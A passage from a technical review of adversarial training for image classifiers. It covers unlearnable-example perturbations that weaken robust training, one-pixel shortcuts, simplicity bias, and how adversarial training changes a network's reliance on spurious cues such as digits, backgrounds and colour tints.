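With ten classes instead of two, the predicted failures are much more common. If the overlaps are independent and follow a bell curve, a crude classifier that averages over whole patterns would fail on about 70% of images under an attack of strength 8/255. Part of the overlap comes from the average brightness of the dataset, which a classifier can subtract. With only the variation around that average, about 64 levels per pixel value, the predicted failure rate is still about 40%. So even a small overlap can make a classifier need information from the photographs.

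As with the cosine patterns, a classifier that compares neighbouring pixels could avoid most of this interference. For example, suppose the dog pattern is +1 at the left of two neighbouring pixel values and −1 at the right, and the ship pattern is the reverse. When the classifier subtracts the right value from the left, the pattern contributes +16 levels for a dog and −16 for a ship, and the attacker can offset at most 12 of those levels.

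An image contains 1,536 separate side-by-side pairs of pixel values, and about one in eight, or 192, distinguishes any two classes in this way. If neighbouring values typically differ by 20 levels, the photograph adds about 1.4 levels to the average over these pairs, while the pattern still adds at least 4 after the attack. Comparing the correct class with all nine others would then fail on about 2% of images. At 8/255, a network could therefore be almost fully robust using the random patterns alone.

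Random patterns therefore fit the interaction account only under certain conditions. Training should collapse only in a narrow range of strengths just above the budget if networks learn something like the neighbour rule, and in a wider range if they learn something closer to the crude average. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report the collapse near β = ε, which is consistent with both. Repeating the test of PGD-trained networks on original and shuffled images with random patterns would show whether the networks combine the patterns with the photographs.

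Random patterns would also make a much cleaner projection control. Removing a photograph's content along ten random directions would eliminate the overlap completely but delete only about 0.3% of the photograph's variation on average, so the picture would look the same. If training on these images no longer collapsed at 6/255, interaction would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it still collapsed, the original control probably worked because it deleted low-frequency content from the photographs.

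## Inserted features that weaken multi-step adversarial training

PGD training still produced robust models on the same patterned images that made FGSM training collapse. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose those patterns in advance, without optimising them to disrupt training. Researchers who want to stop others from training on their photographs use optimisation to find more harmful perturbations, and some greatly reduce the robustness PGD training provides.

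Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues usually put the patterns on both the training and test images. In the experiments below, researchers alter only the training images and test on ordinary ones. A network can therefore do badly just because the test images lack a feature it learned to use, even if the attack worked perfectly throughout training.

### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post photographs that look normal but are useless for training. An adversarial attack looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Their method looks for the one that lowers it most:

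$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \rho} L\big(f_\theta(x+p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the inserted perturbation, called error-minimising noise, and $\rho$ is its largest permitted size, usually 8/255. An image whose loss is already close to zero hardly changes the weights, so the network learns little from it. The noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class. The shared version is an inserted feature much like a cosine pattern, except that an algorithm chooses its form.

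With ordinary training on these images, shared noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from about 95% to 16.4%, and separate noise for each image cut it to 19.9%. Even random noise lowers test accuracy if all images of a class share it, but the network first learns something about the photographs, so stopping training early avoids most of this loss.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, confirmed that networks learn the noise. They moved each training image's noise onto a different image. A network trained on error-minimising noise predicted the class of the image the noise came from 49% of the time, compared with 10% for a network trained on ordinary images.

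Adversarial training removes most of this effect. With a training budget of 8/255, Huang and colleagues got about 85% accuracy on clean test images. Tao and colleagues also found no loss of robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.3%, compared with 47.0% after training on unaltered images.

One reason is that an attacker whose budget is at least as large as the noise can undo it, as in the argument behind Tao and colleagues' Theorem 4. A network that reaches a low worst-case loss on the altered images must therefore also have a low loss on the original photographs, so it can't succeed in training by learning only the noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) use the same idea in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* to argue that protective noise must be larger than the training budget.

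However, much smaller budgets also work, even though they are too small to undo the noise. Fu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several training budgets and noise of up to 8/255, and measured accuracy on clean test images:

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 27.1% |
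| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 48.2% |

On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 raised accuracy from 1.6% to 71.5%, almost the same as with unaltered images. The error-minimising noise is evidently fragile. The optimisation makes the loss low at one exact point, but nothing keeps it low at nearby points, so a small attack can raise it again and give the network something to learn from the photograph.

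The last column of the table shows what happens when the optimisation takes the training attack into account. Fu and colleagues' robust error-minimising noise minimises the loss that remains after an attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \rho}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+p+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The version in the table assumes an attack of 4/255 and allows for random crops and flips, which move the noise around during training. When Fu and colleagues left the crops and flips out of the optimisation, ordinary training still failed, but adversarial training at 2/255 reached 91.8% accuracy instead of 30.7%. They measured only clean accuracy, so their results do not show how the noise affects robustness.

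### Features from the wrong class

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) aims to reduce robustness itself. Its method, ADVIN, adds features of another class to the images in each class, while leaving the labels correct. For example, every dog image might carry features of a frog, and every frog image features of a horse. The network then learns to associate frog features with the label "dog", which is wrong for ordinary test images.

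Wang and colleagues tested each design choice separately. To find out which network should supply the features, they compared perturbations of up to 32/255 made with an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's perturbations barely affected PGD training, while the adversarially trained network's reduced robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%. They concluded that the perturbations must contain robust features, because adversarial training discards non-robust ones.

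They also compared five ways of choosing the wrong class. Three choose separately for each image: a random class, the class the network rates least likely, or the wrong class it rates most likely. None of these did much harm. The other two use a fixed rule, either shifting each class to the next one or swapping classes in pairs, and they reduced robust accuracy to 30–35%. If a fixed rule puts frog features on every dog, those features predict the label "dog" perfectly. Under random assignment, a dog is as likely to carry ship features as frog features, so the inserted features don't help predict the label.

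Finally, they replaced the network pretrained on ordinary images with an untrained one, and alternated between updating the perturbations and adversarially training the network on the perturbed images. This made the perturbations far more harmful. PGD training on the altered CIFAR-10 images gave a robust accuracy of 0.57%, compared with 51.71% for training on unaltered images. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 56.5%. Robust accuracy fell similarly on SVHN, from 56.9% to 0.5%, but less on CIFAR-100, from 27.2% to 11.5%.

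The perturbations also worked on types of network that Wang and colleagues had not used to make them. Robust accuracy was below 1% for ResNet-34 and MobileNet-v2, and 5.0% for VGG-11. Two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, reached at most 1.7%.

The errors do not entirely fit the explanation that the network connects each class's features with the wrong label. If dogs carry frog features in training, the network should tend to classify ordinary frogs as dogs, the class before frogs in the cycle. Likewise, it should tend to classify trucks, the last class in CIFAR-10, as ships, the class before them. Wang and colleagues report that attacked trucks were more often classified as aeroplanes, the class that follows trucks in the cycle. When they swapped classes in pairs, trucks did tend to be classified as ships, but that result does not show which direction the errors run,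 because ships and trucks each carried the other's features.

### Features from the right class

ADVIN's perturbations are four times as large as the usual attack budget. Tao and colleagues tested whether perturbations within the budget could also weaken PGD training. They used the hypocritical perturbations from their Gaussian model, which strengthen features that already indicate the correct class.

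Tao and colleagues make the inserted features by changing each image, by no more than 8/255, to lower a fixed network's loss. This resembles error-minimising noise, but they train the network adversarially with a budget of 2/255, which makes it slightly robust. They chose this budget based on their Gaussian model, in which the harmful features can withstand small perturbations but not the full attack. Of the budgets they tested, 2/255 also did the most damage.

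PGD training on the altered CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255, raised clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most about one percentage point. The other four kinds of perturbation that Tao and colleagues tested at the same size left AutoAttack accuracy between 44.8% and 47.3%.

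The network became less robust, and ordinary multi-step attacks reveal the loss, but this is not catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM also fell, from 56.6% to 47.9%, whereas it usually jumps in catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD with 20 steps was 37.6%, only about two points above accuracy under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is not hiding a larger loss from PGD.

Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell on other datasets too, where Tao and colleagues also tried perturbations that raise the loss on each training image:

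| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | unaltered | 94.0% | 50.5% |
| SVHN | loss raised | 87.5% | 42.5% |
| SVHN | loss lowered (hypocritical) | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | unaltered | 56.2% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | loss raised | 52.1% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | loss lowered (hypocritical) | 62.2% | 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | unaltered | 49.3% | 18.5% |
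| Tiny-ImageNet | loss raised | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | loss lowered (hypocritical) | 55.9% | 12.5% |

Tao and colleagues' theorems predict the direction of these results but not their size. In the Gaussian model, raising the loss does not harm adversarial training, but on SVHN it lowered robust accuracy by eight points. Using the full budget to lower the loss should be as harmful as omitting adversarial training, which leaves a network with 0% accuracy under PGD. But the CIFAR-10 network kept about three quarters of its robustness, so the perturbations offset only part of the training attack.

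Hypocritical perturbations cut accuracy under ordinary training from 94.2% to 75.9%. Error-minimising noise cut it much further, to 22.7%, but did not harm PGD training. How much a perturbation disrupts ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will weaken adversarial training.

### Robust or non-robust features?

Wang and colleagues say that robust features are necessary to make adversarial training fail, while Tao and colleagues say that non-robust features can make it fail. The two claims are compatible because whether a feature is robust depends on its size relative to the attack budget, and an inserted perturbation can change that size.

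In the earlier example, a dog's coat texture changes pixels by only two levels, so it is non-robust under a budget of eight. A hypocritical perturbation could add eight levels, turning +2 into +10 in the training images. The training attack can then reduce the texture only to +2, which still indicates "dog". This makes the texture robust during training, and the network learns to use it. In an ordinary test image the texture is only +2, so an attacker can reverse it.

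ADVIN can insert a feature as strong as 32 levels, and an attack of eight levels leaves at least 24 of them. Such a feature is also robust during training, but it comes from the wrong class, so it can damage clean accuracy as well as robustness.

Robust error-minimising noise causes different failures at different training budgets. Fu and colleagues found that noise of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy from 89.5% to 48.2% when the training budget was 4/255. Tao and colleagues later ran Fu and colleagues' code with its default settings and a training budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 85.6%, slightly higher than after training on unaltered images, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.0% to 33.1%. In the same comparison, hypocritical perturbations reduced AutoAttack accuracy to a similar level, 32.8%, using a version that also allowed for image transformations.

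The size of the training budget helps explain the difference. With a budget as large as the perturbation, a low training loss guarantees a low loss only on the original, unattacked images. By the argument of Theorem 4, guaranteeing robustness to an attack of size $\varepsilon$ requires a budget larger by $\varepsilon$. When the training budget lies between the two, the guarantee covers clean accuracy but not robust accuracy.

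Wang and colleagues' own results also weaken the claim that a robust source network is necessary. When they repeated their alternating procedure but trained the source network normally instead of adversarially, the perturbations still cut robust accuracy by about 46 points, only five fewer than ADVIN. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, presumably also at 32/255, cut robust accuracy from 51.7% to 13.3%. Huang and colleagues had already enlarged their noise to 24/255. Clean accuracy after adversarial training was still 79%, which suggests mild damage, but they did not measure robustness.

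Size alone is not enough, since perturbations of 32/255 from a fixed, ordinarily trained network had almost no effect on adversarial training. The features must also survive the training attack and predict the label consistently. A robust source network makes this easier, but other ways of generating the perturbations can also work.

### Training with a larger budget

The simplest defence is to train with a larger attack. On hypocritically altered CIFAR-10 images, Tao and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 14/255 while still testing at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.4% to 48.6%, slightly higher than after standard training on unaltered images. TRADES worked best with a budget of 12/255 and MART with 14/255, and both reached nearly 48%.

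Clean accuracy was 80.0%, about two points below the figure for unaltered images. This drop is surprisingly small, given how much large budgets usually reduce clean accuracy. The Gaussian model may explain why. If the perturbation strengthened every useful feature by eight levels, an attack of 14 levels would remove those eight and only six of the original ones. The network would then learn roughly what it would have learned from unaltered images with a budget of 6/255. Real perturbations add less, so the effective budget is probably between 6/255 and 14/255.

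Changing the images during training helped less. Blurring them raised AutoAttack accuracy to 40.1%, and removing a random square from each (a technique called Cutout) raised it to 37.6%. Adding random noise made little difference.

Wang and colleagues tested ADVIN with a wider range of training budgets, again with PGD attacks of 8/255 on the test images:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy, unaltered | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
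|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.6% | 18.1% | 29.3% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.2% | 22.2% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| 16/255 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| 32/255 | 34.5% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

A budget of 16/255 restored most of the robustness, although it is only half the maximum size of the perturbations. The general guarantee would require 40/255, enough to undo a perturbation of 32/255 and then perturb the original image by 8/255. Such a large budget would make the network too inaccurate to be useful, since clean accuracy was only about a third even at 32/255. The guarantee covers the worst possible perturbation, and ADVIN's perturbations are evidently easier to counter.

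Someone training on images from the internet would not know how large the inserted perturbations are, or whether there are any. Choosing a budget of 16/255 as a precaution would lower clean accuracy by about 17 points if the images were unaltered. Tao and colleagues also note that finding a suitable budget is slow, because each candidate requires a new adversarial training run.

### How much of the loss comes from the test images

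PGD training on ADVIN images looks very successful on the training data. Wang and colleagues measured over 95% accuracy under attack on the altered training images, compared with about 70% when they trained on unaltered ones. After catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a network is not robust even on its training data.

The mismatch between training and test images must therefore account for much of ADVIN's effect. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 29 points because the features that worked in training were missing or belonged to another class. The network still classified more than half of these images correctly, so it had learned something about the objects. But attacks changed almost all of those correct answers, probably because the network gives the inserted features so much weight that an attacker only has to add a small amount of the wrong ones.

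Hypocritical perturbations strengthen genuine features in the training images, so the network learns features that are weaker in the test images. Clean accuracy still goes up, because these features are useful when nobody attacks them. The mismatch mainly hurts accuracy under attack, because the features in the test images lack the extra strength that protected them in training.

Giving the network some unaltered training images reduces the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues left 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images unaltered, robust accuracy was 37.9% instead of 0.57%. ADVIN's extreme result therefore depends on altering nearly every image. Training on the unaltered images alone gave 35.2%, so adding the ADVIN images helped slightly. With the same share of unaltered images, Tao and colleagues' hypocritical perturbations still lowered PGD accuracy to 43.7%, seven points below the result for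 a fully unaltered dataset.

One could measure the mismatch directly by adding the perturbations to the test images too, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did with their patterns. This is easy when a whole class shares one perturbation. The results are harder to interpret when an algorithm makes a separate perturbation for each image, because the algorithm needs the correct label, and the perturbed test image could then reveal that label in a way an ordinary image would not.

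### A single pixel

An inserted feature can be as small as one pixel. Wu and colleagues changed a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class. They chose the position and an extreme colour for each class so that the new pixel would differ strongly and consistently from the original pixels. A person would hardly notice the change, but a model trained in the ordinary way on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached only 15.6% accuracy on unaltered test images.

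PGD training with a budget of 8/255 did even worse, reaching 11.1% clean accuracy, compared with 82.7% when training on unaltered images and 83.0% when training on images with error-minimising noise. Wu and colleagues did not report robust accuracy, but it can't be higher than clean accuracy, so this network has almost no robustness on ordinary images.

If the experimenter changes a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 255 in all three colour channels, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most eight levels, the attacker can move it back only to 247. The single pixel is therefore a very robust feature under a per-pixel budget.

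The inserted pixel would be much less robust if the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a pixel from black to white in all three channels has a length of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every pixel value in the image by 8/255 has a length of about 1.74. An attacker limited only by total length could restore the pixel completely, but an attacker with the per-pixel budget can reach that length only by spreading the change over the whole image.

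Transforming the training images works better against this feature than adversarial training with PGD does. Ordinary training with Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, gave 61.7% accuracy on unaltered test images, because the square sometimes hides the pixel and the network then has to use the rest of the image. Combining Cutout with RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and geometry, gave 79.7%. When the inserted feature was error-minimising noise instead, the same combination gave only 36.3%, because the noise covers the whole image and is harder to hide.

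Each defence therefore works against only one of the two perturbations, so Wu and colleagues combined the perturbations in a dataset called CIFAR-10-S. Adversarial training on this dataset gave 10.6% clean accuracy. The best result they report is 46.2%, from adversarial training combined with RandAugment.

### Newer perturbations

Many later methods try to withstand adversarial training or image transformations. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review 187 works on unlearnable data and on removing information from trained networks. They describe Segue (2025), which trains a generator network to produce perturbations that resist adversarial training and JPEG compression. They still list adversarial training among the methods that can remove or suppress protective perturbations. They also warn that low test accuracy can make the protection look stronger than it is, because small changes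 to a network's weights may recover knowledge that seemed to be missing.

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied why such simple perturbations are so effective. They made perturbations of up to 8/255 using only a linear classifier, which took less than one minute on a GPU. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached 12.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 92.1% for one trained on unaltered images. They found that networks trained on the altered images behaved more like linear classifiers, and that several older kinds of unlearnable data had the same effect.

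This is nearly the opposite of catastrophic overfitting, in which the loss becomes highly curved. But it fits the results with cosine patterns, where curvature stayed comparatively low if the pattern alone was enough to classify the training images. A network that can rely on a simple inserted feature gains little from learning a more complicated function. Under adversarial training, a perturbation of 8/255 may no longer be enough by itself, so the network also has to learn from the photographs.

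Liu and colleagues judge their perturbations mainly by clean accuracy, as Huang, Fu, Wu and their respective colleagues did. Clean accuracy is a sensible measure if the aim is to stop someone from training a useful classifier. But when the training budget is at least as large as the perturbation, it can fail to reflect the harm, as it did with hypocritical perturbations.

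## Whether adversarial training makes a network ignore a spurious cue

Adversarial training can remove or increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature, or cue, depending largely on whether the attack can erase the cue. A network can withstand every attack within the attack budget and still base its answers on a cue unrelated to the object shown, as the networks trained on Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' strongest patterns did. Robust accuracy does not reveal this reliance if the test images carry the same cue as the training images.

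### A digit above a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed handwritten digits from MNIST above photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class shows a zero above a car, and every image in the other shows a one above a truck. Either half of the image is nearly enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

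To find out which half a trained network uses, they replace that half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image from either class. The replaced half then says nothing about the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when the digits are random, the network depends on the digits. If nothing changes when the photographs are random, the network ignores the photographs. (The score is 50% rather than close to 0%, as on the shuffled set, because a random digit is right half the time.)

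Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks and measured how well each separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the photographs were randomized, all four still scored 1.00. When the digits were randomized, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Other choices of digits and objects gave the same result. The photographs were learnable, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

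### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues attribute this result to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that needs one piece is simpler than a feature that needs six because the classes alternate along it in seven bands.

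The bias can be so strong that networks ignore every banded feature, as they did in synthetic data with one single-cut feature and 249 banded ones. In another dataset, the single-cut feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 banded features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the single-cut feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and none solved the problem.

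They also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each example has $d$ coordinates. The first coordinate equals $y$. The second is 0 if $y = -1$, and +1 or −1 with equal probability if $y = +1$. The rest are noise. Either of the first two coordinates identifies the class, but they affect early training very differently. The average of $y x_1$ is 1, while the average of $y x_2$ is 0 because its positive and negative values cancel. The weights on the first coordinate therefore grow steadily, while those on the second receive almost no gradient. By the time the network classifies nearly all examples correctly, its weights on the first coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

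This proof covers data that a single straight cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extend the theory to other data in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They show that if the initial weights are small, the neurons that matter early in training cluster around a few directions, however many neurons the network has. They also suspected that training to a very low loss strengthens simplicity bias, and their experiments with digits and photographs support this.

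The order in which features appear in training also matters. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on banded features and trained it further with a single-cut feature, but this did not always remove the reliance completely. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that how reliable a cue is early in training affects how much a model depends on it later.

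### Adversarial training that leaves the digit readable

Adversarial training might be expected to break this habit, since it penalises features that an attacker can change. Shah and colleagues trained three of the convolutional networks on their combined images with PGD. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels. Accuracy under this attack rose from about 0% to 98–99%, and clean accuracy stayed close to 100%. With random digits, however, accuracy was still about 50%, so the networks continued to ignore the photographs. (The published table labels this figure as accuracy with random photographs. That must be a mistake, because it would mean that the networks used only the photographs.)

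Shah and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not fix simplicity bias. But under this attack, it makes sense to rely on the digit. MNIST digits are mostly pure white on pure black. The attack can darken the white strokes to about 178 and brighten the background to about 77, which leaves the digit easy to read. It damages the photographs much more, since the budget is nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. If an attacker moves two photographs towards each other, they become identical at every pixel value where they differed by less than 153 levels. Few reliable differences between cars and trucks are likely to survive this. The networks were also already 98–99% robust, so using the photographs could have improved their robustness only slightly.

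Another of their experiments provides better evidence for the conclusion. Each example had ten simpler features, each with five bands separated by narrow gaps, and ten complex ones, each with seven bands separated by wide gaps. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand attacks up to a Euclidean length of 0.62, while one that used only the simpler ten could withstand attacks up to 0.30. When attacks were limited to 0.25 or less, sufficiently large networks became fully robust using only the simpler features. When the limit was 0.30 or more, they needed the complex features too, but training failed and they did no better than guessing. Training may therefore fail to find a harder solution even when the easy one no longer works.

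### An attack that can overwrite the digit

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, repeated the experiment on digits and photographs with a different attack. Their attack could change the digit half as much as it liked, even turning a zero into a one, but could not touch the photograph. The table shows accuracy on intact test images, followed by accuracy with random digits:

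| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% → 49.1% | 100.0% → 48.9% | 100.0% → 48.8% |
| Attack of up to 0.3 on the whole image | 100.0% → 51.6% | 99.9% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 49.2% |
| Unlimited attack on the digit only | 91.3% → 91.2% | 89.7% → 88.6% | 91.5% → 90.8% |

With the new attack, random digits lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the networks had almost stopped using the digits. Accuracy on intact images fell by about nine points because the networks no longer relied much on a cue that always indicated the correct label on those images.

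Tao and colleagues treat the digit as tampering that the attack can undo, so the explanation of why adversarial training protects against unlearnable examples also applies to the digit.

The method works only if the experimenter knows where the cue is and the cue is separate from the object. It also doesn't train the networks against changes to the photograph half of the image, so an ordinary attack on that half would probably fool them.

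Adversarial training with a standard attack can make a network ignore a spurious cue if the cue is faint. In the same paper, Tao and colleagues added one random pattern per class to the CIFAR-10 training images, with a maximum size of 8/255. Ordinary training on these images gave 10.1% accuracy on unmarked test images, no better than guessing. PGD training with a budget of 8/255 gave 84.6%, compared with 85.2% for PGD training on unmarked images. Training with random noise of the same size gave only 27.6%. As with N-FGSM, random noise hardly hides such a pattern, whereas an attack can shift every pixel in the direction opposite to the pattern.

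### How adversarial training can increase reliance on a cue

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied what happens when the attack leaves the cue largely intact. In their mathematical model, a linear function with weights $\theta$ predicts a number $Y$ from Gaussian features $X$. Only some of the features, the core ones, actually determine $Y$. The others are spurious and merely correlate with the core features. The expected loss under attack is

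$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\big(Y - \langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big] = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical prediction error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attacker can always increase the size of the error by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $q$-norm, where $q$ depends on the type of attack.

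Suppose a spurious feature is an almost perfect copy of a core feature. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of ½ on each. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the most an attacker can change the model's output is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is 1 when all the weight is on the core feature and about 0.71 when it is split. Splitting the weight therefore makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features.

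If the attacker's budget limits the change to each feature separately, as per-pixel budgets do, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 whether or not the weight is split between the two features, so splitting doesn't reduce the damage, and using the spurious feature only makes the prediction slightly less accurate. However, if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone gives almost the same prediction. The attacker can then do only a third of the damage, so the network does better by relying on the spurious feature.

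Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core features and three spurious ones. Under Euclidean attacks, larger budgets increased the share of the weights on the spurious features. Under attacks that limit each feature separately, that share rose only if the researchers scaled up the spurious features. Models that used spurious features also had larger drops in performance when the correlations changed in new data.

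The model is simple and linear, and it keeps core and spurious features completely separate, whereas in a photograph an object's colour could be part of both.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained with PGD. Ten were trained with Euclidean budgets from 0.25 to 5, and ten with per-pixel budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The gap between the two accuracies measures how much a network relies on the background. Another, Waterbirds, compares accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds and birds with mismatched ones, such as a land bird on water.

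| Test | Euclidean training: larger gap than ordinary training | Per-pixel training: larger gap than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 networks |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 networks | 6 of 10 networks |

There is fairly strong evidence that Euclidean adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious cues. Random backgrounds reduced ImageNet-9 accuracy by a relative 18.9% for a ResNet50 trained with a Euclidean budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for an ordinarily trained ResNet50. The counts for per-pixel training are about what we would expect if it had no consistent effect.

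Lower accuracy alone can't explain the difference between the Euclidean and per-pixel networks, because each Euclidean network in this comparison had a per-pixel counterpart with roughly the same accuracy on ordinary images. Without that match, accuracy could be a competing explanation, since adversarial training reduces it and less accurate networks tend to rely more on backgrounds, according to earlier research described in *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025).

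In some cases, per-pixel training seemed to make networks rely less on backgrounds than ordinary training did, and Moayeri and colleagues could not explain why. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic data with one core feature and one spurious feature, and varied how easy each feature was to use and how often the two agreed. Per-pixel attacks reduced reliance on the spurious feature if the two agreed only moderately often, or if the core feature was easier to use. If the spurious feature was easier to use and nearly always agreed with the label, both types of attack could increase reliance on it.

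A rough calculation shows that an attack can make a spurious feature either less or more useful relative to the core feature, depending on how often the spurious feature points toward the correct label. Suppose the core feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label, while the spurious feature has a size of 1.5 but points the right way in only 70% of examples, so its average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.6. A per-pixel attack of 0.1 lowers the two averages to 0.9 and 0.5, removing 10% of the core feature's average and 17% of the spurious feature's. If the spurious feature points the right way in 95% of examples, its average is 1.35 and the attack removes only about 7%, so it becomes more useful relative to the core feature.

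These results come from classifiers with only two input features, so they don't show which case applies to photographs. Newer image networks still use backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues shrank ImageNet objects to one sixteenth of the image's area and placed them at the centre of either their own background or a random one. A vision transformer recognised 44.8% of the objects on their own backgrounds but 7.2% on random ones. When the objects covered a quarter of the image, the figures were 71.3% and 46.4%. This network was trained in the ordinary way, so the test doesn't show whether adversarial training would make it rely on backgrounds more or less.

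### A cue that raises measured robustness

Moayeri and colleagues then added spurious cues to CIFAR-10. They assigned a red tint to five of the classes and a green tint to the other five, and tinted images by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel. The tint matched the assigned colour 95% of the time in the strongest version and 50% of the time in the weakest, where it was uninformative about the class. They trained ResNet18 networks without adversarial attacks, then attacked test images that had the same kind of tint.

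The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the network was under attack. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The tint helps because it is too large for the attacker to remove. It raises red or green by about 64 levels. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower red by eight levels and raise green by eight, which removes only 16 of the 64 levels between the two channels. The network can therefore still use the tint to identify which group of five classes the image probably belongs to. The attacker has to make the network predict one of the four wrong classes in that group, instead of any of the nine wrong classes.

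Moayeri and colleagues use this result to argue against the view that spurious features make networks vulnerable to attack. The result shows that a spurious feature can raise robust accuracy, but only on images where the feature is still reliable. Swapping the tints would mislead the network even without an attack. The tint experiments also involve no adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues partly fill this gap by retraining both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 objects with either matching or random backgrounds. Matching backgrounds improved accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy in nearly all cases.

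Natural cues may have a similar effect. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for ImageNet classes that networks can recognise from about 5% of an image's frequencies, which often correspond to textures. Both convolutional networks and transformers were more accurate on these classes under FGSM with a budget of 4/255. But FGSM is a one-step attack, which can overstate robustness, and these classes may also be easier for other reasons.

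### Cue strength and attack budget

The results seem to conflict only if one expects adversarial training to tell spurious features from genuine ones. It has no information about which is which, and penalises a feature only to the extent that the attack can change it:

| Cue | Strength of the cue | What the attack may change | Can the attack erase the cue? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class patterns (Tao and colleagues) | up to 8 levels | 8 levels everywhere | yes | the network largely ignores the patterns |
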